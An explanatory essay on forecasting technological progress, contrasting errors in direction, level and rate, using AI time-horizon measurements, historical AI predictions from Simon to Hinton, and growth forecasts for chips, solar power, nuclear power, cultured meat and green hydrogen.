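# Getting the Direction of AI Progress Right but the Rate Wrong

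## What does it mean to be right about the direction and wrong about the rate?

Forecasts of technological progress usually combine a claim about direction (a quantity will rise or fall, or a machine will eventually do some job) with a claim about rate, or how fast it will happen. A forecaster can get the direction right and the rate badly wrong. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) have done this, some predicting progress too fast and others too slow. The difference matters to anyone who has to prepare for a capability before it arrives, because an otherwise good plan based on the wrong year may come too late to help.

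Researchers track AI progress mostly with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score each new model. Arguments about the speed of progress often depend on one measure built from such tasks, the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the usual version as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

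### Level, rate and the logarithmic scale

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Its *level* is its value at one date, so its level after 3 years is 8. Its *rate* is how fast the level changes, given either as a growth factor (here 2 per year) or as a *doubling time* (here 12 months). A doubling time of D months is equivalent to a growth factor of 2^(12/D) per year. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time of the best models' time horizons at around 7 months for 2019 to 2025, a growth factor of about 3.3 per year. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, a growth factor of roughly 10 per year.

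*Acceleration* here means that the rate itself rises, so the doubling time shortens. In everyday usage, many people would say the series above is speeding up, because it adds 1, then 2, then 4, then 8, but its doubling time is constant, so it does not accelerate in this narrower sense. *Saturation* means that growth slows as a quantity nears a ceiling, as a benchmark score's growth must when the score gets close to 100%.

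On an ordinary chart, steady doubling looks like a curve that lies nearly flat and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much height as the step from 16 to 32, and the curve becomes a straight line. In symbols, if the starting level is L₀ and the doubling time is D, the level at time t is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/D), and therefore log₂ L(t) = log₂ L₀ + t/D.

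The right-hand side is a straight line in t. The starting level fixes its height and the doubling time fixes its slope. For the series above, the logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Acceleration bends the line upwards, and saturation flattens it.

A straight line means that equal multiples of task length take equal time, even if some are harder to achieve than others. Fithian refitted METR's data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. If AI models had improved at an even pace, the length of the tasks they could complete would have grown quickly at first, and then the growth would have seemed to slow down.

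### The same error at a fixed date and at a fixed level

Suppose the best model's time horizon is 1 hour today. A forecaster expects it to double every 7 months, but it doubles every 6. After five years the forecaster expects 2^(60/7), or about 380 hours, which is nine or ten working weeks. The actual figure is 2^10, or 1,024 hours, about half a working year. At that point the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.7.

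The same forecast sounds much better if we hold the level fixed and compare dates. The forecaster expected 1,024 hours after ten doublings of 7 months each, or 70 months, but it took only 60. The forecast was therefore ten months off over five years.

The gap between the two readings widens with time. The forecaster's waiting times are always seven-sixths of the real ones, so the date error grows in proportion to the real wait, while the level error compounds. After ten years, the forecast is 20 months late and too low by a factor of more than 7.

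The date error equals the forecast doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and actual levels, so each factor of two in level adds one doubling time. An eightfold miss is an error of 18 months if the forecaster assumed a doubling every six months, and six years if they assumed one every two years. When growth is slow, the level error instead makes the forecast look better than the date error does. A quantity forecast to grow 2% a year that comes in 10% below forecast is more than five years behind schedule.

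The right reading depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who needs a safeguard in place before models reach a given ability cares about the date, while someone who must say how capable models will be at the end of a five-year programme cares about the level. Problems arise when a forecaster picks the reading after seeing the result.

### Four errors that are easy to confuse

A rate error is only one way a forecast of a growing quantity can fail. The table below compares a forecast that the quantity will start at 1 and double every year with four things that might happen instead.

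| Year | Forecast | Wrong starting level | Wrong rate | Unforeseen acceleration | Unforeseen saturation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 81 | 32 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 243 | 128 | 10 |

If the starting level is wrong, the forecast is too low by the same factor every year and late by the same amount, here one year. On a logarithmic chart, the forecast and actual lines are parallel. If the rate is wrong, the lines start together and separate immediately. If growth accelerates unexpectedly, the forecast matches the outcome for three years, until growth jumps from twofold to fourfold a year. If growth saturates unexpectedly, the forecast also starts well, but the quantity has a ceiling at 10. By year 5 the level is off by a factor of about three, which looks like an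 ordinary miss, but the date error for a level of 32 is infinite because the quantity never reaches that level.

The columns for a wrong starting level and for acceleration both show 32 in year 4, so anyone who looks only at that year cannot tell a bad initial measurement from a real change of pace. The difference matters because a single adjustment to the whole line corrects a bad measurement, but after a change of pace the old line can no longer be used to forecast.

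Estimates of AI time horizons can be much more uncertain about the level than about the rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's numbers to allow for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months, however long the trend continues. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

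A recent forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, shows this ambiguity. In mid-January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. Steady growth to 24 hours would have reached about 6 hours by early March, but by then METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included the forecast path, so it was impossible to tell from that estimate alone whether progress was faster than forecast or the measurement was noisy. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to Cotra's median,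 though on a new and harder set of tasks. METR had warned in January that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, so comparing the two figures does not settle whether the forecast was too slow.

### When a direction claim carries information

Credit for getting the direction right depends on how easily the forecaster could have got it wrong. "AI will improve" is very hard to get wrong, because the best score so far on a benchmark cannot fall, so the forecast fails only if progress stops completely.

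In the 1980s, the prediction that neural networks would overtake hand-written rules was useful even without a date. Much of the field then built programs out of rules that human experts had dictated, and many researchers regarded neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights, as a dead end. If the prediction was right, a large and well-funded research programme was heading the wrong way, and a student or a funder could act on that. The same prediction would have been uninformative in 2020, because neural networks had already overtaken hand-written rules.

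In information theory, a claim that informed people gave probability p beforehand carries −log₂ p bits of information when it comes true. That is about 0.01 bits if they all rated it at 99%, and 3.3 bits if they rated it at 10%. A fair test of a direction claim is therefore whether it ruled out what well-informed people who disagreed with the forecaster expected at the time. If no such people existed, only the predicted rate was informative.

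In politics and economics, even the direction of change can be hard to predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked some 280 experts questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. According to Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the Cato Institute, the average expert's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Forecasters therefore deserve some credit for correctly predicting the direction of inflation, but very little for predicting that computers will get faster, so their forecasts about computers should be judged by how accurately they predict the rate.

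### "Just off on timing"

Tetlock's study ran for about twenty years, gathered some 28,000 predictions and appeared in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. Besides scoring the forecasts, Tetlock recorded what the experts said when they failed. They were often surprised: in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events in which experts had 90% confidence happened about 70% of the time. (Tetlock later worked on identifying superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The firm Good Judgment, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, uses the name more narrowly, for its own forecasters and their team-based method.)

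LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences that the experts used, including that the forecast was right but the timing was wrong. Others were that an unlikely shock had intervened, that the forecast was nearly right, and that the error had been the prudent one to make. The familiar wording, that the experts "insist that they were just off on timing", comes from Louis Menand's review in the *New Yorker*, quoted in Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”*.

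Tetlock also measured how much such defences protected a belief. He compared experts' changes in confidence with Bayes' theorem, which gives the amount by which a failed prediction should lower confidence. Say a forecaster is 75% sure of a theory that gives an event an 80% chance of happening by 2030, while the rival theory gives it a 20% chance. If the event doesn't happen by then, the forecaster's confidence in the theory should drop to about 43%. LeCompte reports that the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea, lowered their confidence by only 19% of the required amount after a wrong forecast. In this example they would still be 69% sure. The more eclectic foxes made 59% of the required change and would end at 56%. When a forecast came true, hedgehogs raised their confidence by 80% of the required amount.

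A timing defence makes a forecast unfalsifiable when no amount of delay would count against it. In November 2010, 23 economists, academics and investors wrote to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, that its bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". Four years later, with inflation still low, Bloomberg (2014) interviewed nine of the signatories, and all who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson referred reporters to an earlier blog post in which he stressed the word "risk" and told readers to "note the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date", and gave a number, core inflation above 2%, without a date. US inflation jumped in 2021 and 2022, after a pandemic and a different round of stimulus. Without a date in the forecast,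 a signatory could count that rise as a success, but could also have kept waiting if it had never happened.

Such vagueness is common. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to establish how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. The first obstacle was that forecasters had often stated their predictions too imprecisely for anyone to judge.

Still, "right but late" is sometimes true, and a rule that always rejected it would throw out good forecasts. The best evidence for it is measured movement towards the predicted outcome. If someone expected five doublings at 12 months each and they are arriving every 15 months, we can calculate how late the forecast is running and the new arrival date. If nothing has moved, we can't tell a late forecast from a wrong one. Tetlock describes such a case in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter.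 Some supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq argued that the missing weapons would yet turn up, "so, be patient". Each month of fruitless searching made that less likely, but they did not account for this when they asked for patience.

If a forecaster published a range of dates in advance, a miss near its edge is unremarkable, but a range offered only after the miss is worth little. A forecaster who blames bad timing should also name a new date, accept some loss of confidence in the underlying theory, and say what would count as plain failure. They should also allow their opponents the same defence. LeCompte notes that Tetlock's experts used the near-miss defence for themselves but denied it to their rivals. When Tetlock tried giving partial credit for claimed near misses across the whole study, hedgehogs gained the most because they had more misses to excuse, but they drew level with the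 foxes only when the credit was implausibly large.

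## Which forecasts of AI before 2021 named the right outcome and the wrong date?

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years, which the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes. The first was that a computer would become world chess champion, if the rules let it compete. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after the speech.

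Dividing the forecast interval by the actual one gives a simple measure of the error, and a ratio below 1 means that the forecast was too fast. Here the ratio is 10/39.5, or about 0.25, so computer chess advanced at about a quarter of the speed that Simon and Newell expected.

Of the other three predictions, one was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Computers have since done so, but it took longer. The third was that a computer would compose music of real aesthetic value, and critics still have to judge whether that has happened. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Psychology did not develop that way, so this prediction was wrong about the direction as well as the date.

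In an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again "for the same reasons". But the chess forecast came true for a different reason. The speech's argument was that computers had begun to solve problems by heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use, whereas Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions very fast.

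### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that "in about fifty years' time" computers with about 10⁹ bits of memory would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes.

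The hardware arrived on time, as home computers with 128 megabytes of memory, about 10⁹ bits, were common around 2000. But no program of that period could play the game to Turing's standard. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which interrogators compared a person with a language model, a program trained on text to predict the next word. The interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, to be the human 73% of the time. On that evidence, what Turing expected to take fifty years took seventy-five, a ratio of forecast to actual time of 0.67.

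Turing's forecast came true earlier if read literally, because it required a machine to fool only 30% of interrogators. In 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy fooled a third of the judges at a contest, though few researchers thought this was the achievement Turing had in mind.

Turing's larger error was to underestimate how much memory the job would need. The roboticist Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says the numerical weights of a large language model take up over a terabyte, about 8,000 times Turing's figure. A program might one day succeed with less memory, but the first ones to succeed needed far more than Turing expected.

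### Radiologists: what a machine can do and who still has a job

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", then added, "It might be 10 years". (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) Most retellings leave out the 10-year estimate.

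The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from the advice that came with it. The prediction was about how well a machine would do a radiologist's work. The advice also depended on hospitals then needing fewer radiologists.

Ten years later, Hinton's prediction looks respectable. Knowable Magazine describes AI in 2026 as a colleague that "matches or exceeds" the performance of physicians. Two years earlier, a doctor in training had insisted in the New Republic article that deep learning could not do a radiologist's job. Both can be right, since reading images is only part of the job. If AI matched radiologists at reading images after about ten years, Hinton's ratio of predicted to actual time is 0.5 for his five-year figure and 1 for his ten-year figure.

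The advice has done much worse. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown 55% since 2016, to 400. Hinton has since conceded, according to The Decoder, that he overestimated the speed of change and looked too narrowly at image analysis. He maintains that the general direction was right. That is fair for reading scans, where machines have measurably improved, but so far even the direction has been wrong for employment.

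### Self-driving cars

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, made two forecasts on 25 September 2012, when California's governor signed a bill on driverless cars at the company's headquarters. He said "You can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). He also expected autonomous vehicles to be commercially available within a decade (MPR News, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, 2012).

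Google's car project, now called Waymo, opened rides without a driver to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after the ceremony. The ratio is about 0.6 for the first remark and 1.25, slightly too slow, for the second. However, Google planned at the time of the ceremony to work with carmakers, and if "commercially available" meant a car that anyone could buy, the second forecast has also failed. Whether the speaker was too fast or too slow therefore depends on which remark a writer picks and what counts as fulfilling it.

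On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long table of dated predictions, which he has scored every year since. He also tracks twenty forecasts about self-driving cars by industry executives, collected in 2017. Eighteen of these had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled.

Brooks may also have erred in the other direction, by predicting too late a date. In January 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025, he conceded, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". If that service counts, it took at most seven years, where Brooks had predicted at least fourteen. He does not accept that it counts, because the cars call on remote staff when they get stuck. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he puts such cases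 in a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like the predicted achievement but depend on hidden human help.

The objection has some force, but how much depends on how often people step in. Brooks repeats a belief that they do so every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports regulators' data for the third quarter of 2026 showing 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The two figures may measure different things, since a remote worker might also answer a question from a car that has not stopped. Still, by the only published count, the cars do nearly all the driving themselves.

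Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. It operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Brooks also predicted that driverless ride services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he said that forecast was safe because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in a single year. Growing from 15 cities to 50 would mean more than tripling, which is still unlikely.

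### Go: a century that lasted nineteen years

In July 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. The board game has too many possible moves for simple search to work. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. The win over Lee came less than 19 years after Hut's forecast, less than a fifth of the time he had suggested.

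The pessimists about Go had a good argument. In the same article David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search worthless for the game and said that a program would have to "play smart like a person". He was largely right. AlphaGo still searched, but it relied on neural networks that had learned to pick out promising moves and judge positions. The Go experts reasoned better than Simon, who was right about the chess outcome for the wrong reasons. But their argument didn't give them a date, because nobody could tell from the state of the art in 1997 how soon such networks would work.

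### Forecasting the price of computation

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to avoid guessing about research breakthroughs by asking when computers would match the brain's processing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would do so in the 2020s.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, bases his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job engineers could most easily imitate. He calculates that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

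Moravec had reached this forecast after some much worse ones. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, sets out how his expectations had changed:

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer built with a large public effort | Late 1990s |
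| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates depended on someone spending billions of dollars on AI, and nobody did. For decades AI researchers worked on machines that ran about a million instructions per second, even as the price of such a machine fell from a million dollars to tens of thousands. The later dates depended only on prices continuing to fall. Moravec raised the computing requirement tenfold and cut the budget tenfold, but these dates barely changed, partly because prices had begun to fall faster in the 1990s.

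That price forecast held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to Moravec's 10¹⁴. The comparison is rough, since a graphics card is not a complete computer and its operations are not exactly the instructions Moravec counted. But an error of a factor of two would shift the date by only one doubling period.

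The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the same trend in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but his forecast was less accurate. He expected a machine costing a few thousand dollars to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2019, two hundred times Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that a $1,600 laptop of the time ran about 500 million instructions per second. To reach Kurzweil's level from there in twenty years, speed would have had to double about every 10 months. From the laptop to the RTX 4090, it doubled about every 16 months. Kurzweil was right that computing would get cheaper but wrong about how fast, and he also used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power than Moravec did.

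Neither forecast established how people would use the hardware. Moravec expected robots to use it, and he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Most people who bought an RTX 4090 used it to play games, and the first widely used AI systems with broad abilities were language models running in data centres. Robots are well behind those models. Brooks wrote in 2026 that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could find its way around almost any American home.

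### A measured trend that did not continue

Moravec assumed that nobody would pay for enormous computers, which stopped being true after 2012. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase, so most of the growth must have come from developers paying to use more chips for longer.

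OpenAI advised preparing for much more capable systems "as long as this trend continues", but it did not forecast that the trend would last. Two months later, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this speed would quickly become unaffordable.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues later estimated that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, compared with OpenAI's 3.4 months. That is growth of about 4.3 times per year instead of 11.5. Someone who extended OpenAI's line for four years would have expected an 18,000-fold increase, while the slower rate gives about 340-fold. They would have expected the 340-fold increase about 19 months too early. Part of the gap may come from the choice of AI models and not from a slowdown, because the two periods overlap and the second analysis used a larger collection. Either way, the growth OpenAI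 described was real and remained very fast by the standards of computing, but the 3.4-month doubling time was a poor guide to later years.

### What the remembered forecasts leave out

The table below compares the forecasts that have a reasonably clear date.

| Forecast | Forecast interval (years) | Actual interval (years) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 10 | 39.5 | 0.25 |
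| Turing, 1950: imitation game | About 50 | 75 | 0.67 |
| Hinton, 2016: reading scans | 5, perhaps 10 | About 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Brin, 2012: public can experience driverless cars | 5 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Brooks, 2018: unrestricted driverless taxis | At least 14 | At most 7, if remote help is allowed | At least 2 |
| Moravec, 1998: brain-scale cheap hardware | 22 to 32 | About 25 | About 1 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: brain-scale cheap hardware | 20 | More than 23 | Below 0.9 |
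| Hut, 1997: Go | 100 | About 19 | Over 5 |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake. The table lists forecasts that people still talk about, which are the ones that came from someone famous, sounded bold or failed in an amusing way. A researcher who guessed in 1957 that computer chess would take "thirty or forty years" would have been nearly right, but the guess would not be in the table because nobody would have had a reason to quote it.

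The date when failed forecasts are collected adds a second distortion. Suppose an event will happen in year 30, and 59 forecasters each name a different year from 1 to 59, so that as many are too early as too late. Someone who collects failed forecasts in year 20 will find twenty, all too early. The forecasters who named a year after 30 are also wrong, but nobody can know that yet. Collections of failed predictions about human-level AI have this bias for as long as people disagree about whether such AI exists. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive, lists dozens of expired deadlines, including a 2001 guess that self-improving AI would take off around 2008 or 2010. Such an archive is useful for finding old quotations, but not for estimating how often forecasters were wrong.

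In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead, but the predictions contradicted one another considerably and resembled earlier ones that had already failed. If forecasters keep giving the same waiting time, the predicted date gets a year later every year, and their answer reflects what feels like a sensible interval more than the state of research.

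Their paper also concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion came from a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to AI Impacts, the public dataset did not divide the forecasters into experts and non-experts. The comparison therefore cannot establish whether experts did better.

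The best protection against selection is to score a complete list fixed in advance. Open Philanthropy (2017) did this for 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000, and found them overconfident even on a generous reading of "very likely". A complete list can still be lopsided. Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" some year, so he scores a success however late it happens. He predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and when the 2025 share was below 8.5%, he marked the prediction as accurate, while admitting that the prediction was probably "wildly optimistic". A survey that asks many researchers the same questions avoids both problems. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the overall pace predicted in one such survey of AI researchers, from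 2016, to be "just right".

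## How well have growth rates been forecast for other technologies?

People who forecast computer chips, solar panels or nuclear reactors got many growth rates badly wrong, even though they have had an easier job than people who forecast AI. They can count components, watts and dollars, and some have decades of data.

### Moore's law

The best-known growth rate in technology comes from *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), an article about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. Gordon Moore, who then ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated that components were cheapest at 50 per chip and noted that this number had roughly doubled every year. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change within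 ten years, which meant 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) found that the number of components on the most complex chips had kept doubling about every year. His forecast had done well, although it was for the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, which is not always the most complex chip.

Moore, by then at Intel, based his new forecast on the sources of past growth rather than simply extending the trend for another ten years. Since 1959 the number of components on a chip had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but the newest memory design wasted so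 little space that he expected better designs to add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

Once cleverness stops contributing, the remaining pace is one doubling every 21 months, since a 640-fold increase over 16 years is 9.3 doublings.

Yearly doubling would have produced chips with 67 million components by 1985. Moore's revised forecast was "several million". The million-bit memory chips that came on the market in the mid-1980s had a little over two million components, so his revised forecast was a bit high, while the old rate would have been too high by a factor of about 30. It was never in doubt that component counts would keep rising, and Moore could correct the rate before the slowdown arrived because he knew which sources of growth were running out.

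### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected in its 2010 *World Energy Outlook* that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level in January 2015, according to an analysis cited in pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. The IEA had projected that this would take about 14 years, more than three times the little more than four years it took.

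The error looks worse at a fixed date. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) puts the world's solar capacity at about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025, including more than 600 GW added that year. Capacity at the end of 2024 was therefore about 2,200 GW, twelve times the projection.

Many of the agency's figures are scenarios, which show what would follow from a given set of policies, so it is a little unfair to grade them as forecasts. But companies that sell market forecasts also underestimated solar growth. In 2019, Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The world installed about 540 GW in 2024. BloombergNEF's highest 2019 forecast for 2021 was 157 GW, and it later raised its range to 160 to 209 GW.

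A study of all the IEA's Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarises, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewable electricity, especially solar, were mostly too low. Total demand is easier to forecast because it grows slowly, which keeps errors in its projected level small.

Forecasters underestimated how fast the cost of solar would fall. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of the cost of building solar systems from 2010 to 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose models of the economy, energy and climate inform international climate policy. On average, they had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had costs falling by as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which over ten years is a fall of 80%, compared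 with 23% at the average projected rate.

Part of the reason was that modellers had set limits by hand. Many models had a floor below which the cost of solar could not fall, and a cap on how fast countries could build it. Modellers added these limits because without them a model could switch the world to solar implausibly fast. Actual costs then fell below one floor after another. In effect, the modellers had assumed saturation and set it much too early.

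Experts also expected too little progress when researchers asked them for forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with earlier forecasts, some from experts and others from simple statistical models that extend past cost trends. The median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The models still did better than the experts, whose ranges were too narrow and contained the true cost much less often.

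The six technologies are not independent tests, because governments supported most of them over the same years. Meng and colleagues suspect that this support, along with wider social and market changes, pushed all their costs down together.

In newer comparisons, costs also fell faster than experts forecast. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) reports that some 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024. The cost of wind power fell so much faster than experts had predicted in 2015 that the 2050 forecasts in a 2020 survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, were half the earlier ones.

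Extending the past trend would have improved forecasts of solar costs, but it would have made forecasts of the amount of solar energy too high. Farmer and Lafond (2015) noted in *How predictable is technological progress?* that if past growth continued, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They offered this as a rough extrapolation without error bars. Panels with a capacity of 2,800 GW, running at about 15% of capacity on average over day and night, produce about 3,700 terawatt-hours a year, which is only about 3% of the energy that people and businesses use.

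The IEA's forecasts may also be more accurate now. In October 2025 it expected nearly 600 GW of new solar capacity for that year, a slight dip from 2026 to 2028, and close to 700 GW in 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The figure for 2025 turned out only slightly too low. If the rest of the forecast is right, total capacity will grow by about 13% in 2030, compared with 27% in 2025, and doubling the IEA's projections to correct for its past underestimates would overestimate growth.

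### Nuclear power, cultured meat and green hydrogen

In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency projected more than 4,000 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, but actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 GW. Capacity in 1974 was roughly 60 GW, so the projection required growth of about 18% a year, while actual growth averaged 7%. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

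Way and colleagues point out that nuclear energy grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have in recent decades. A trend line fitted to that growth would not have predicted the later slowdown in nuclear power. The visible difference was in costs, which rose for nuclear power and fell steadily for solar and wind.

Companies that grow meat from animal cells have also missed their target dates. In 2017 the American firm Hampton Creek said it would have a product on sale by the end of 2018. It made its first sale, of chicken in a Singapore restaurant, in December 2020, so it took about three and a half years instead of one and a half. Larger claims have been further off. The consultancy McKinsey wrote in 2021 that the market could reach $25 billion by 2030, but producers still sell tiny amounts, and several US states have banned the product.

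Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, has fallen behind in the same way. Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects and found that developers had finished only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule. In 2020 the European Union set a target of at least 6 GW of electrolysers, the machines that split the water, by 2024, but it ended that year with well under 1 GW. Costs are hard to forecast at such an early stage. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that equally defensible models can give quite different future costs for electrolysers even when they assume the same rate of learning.

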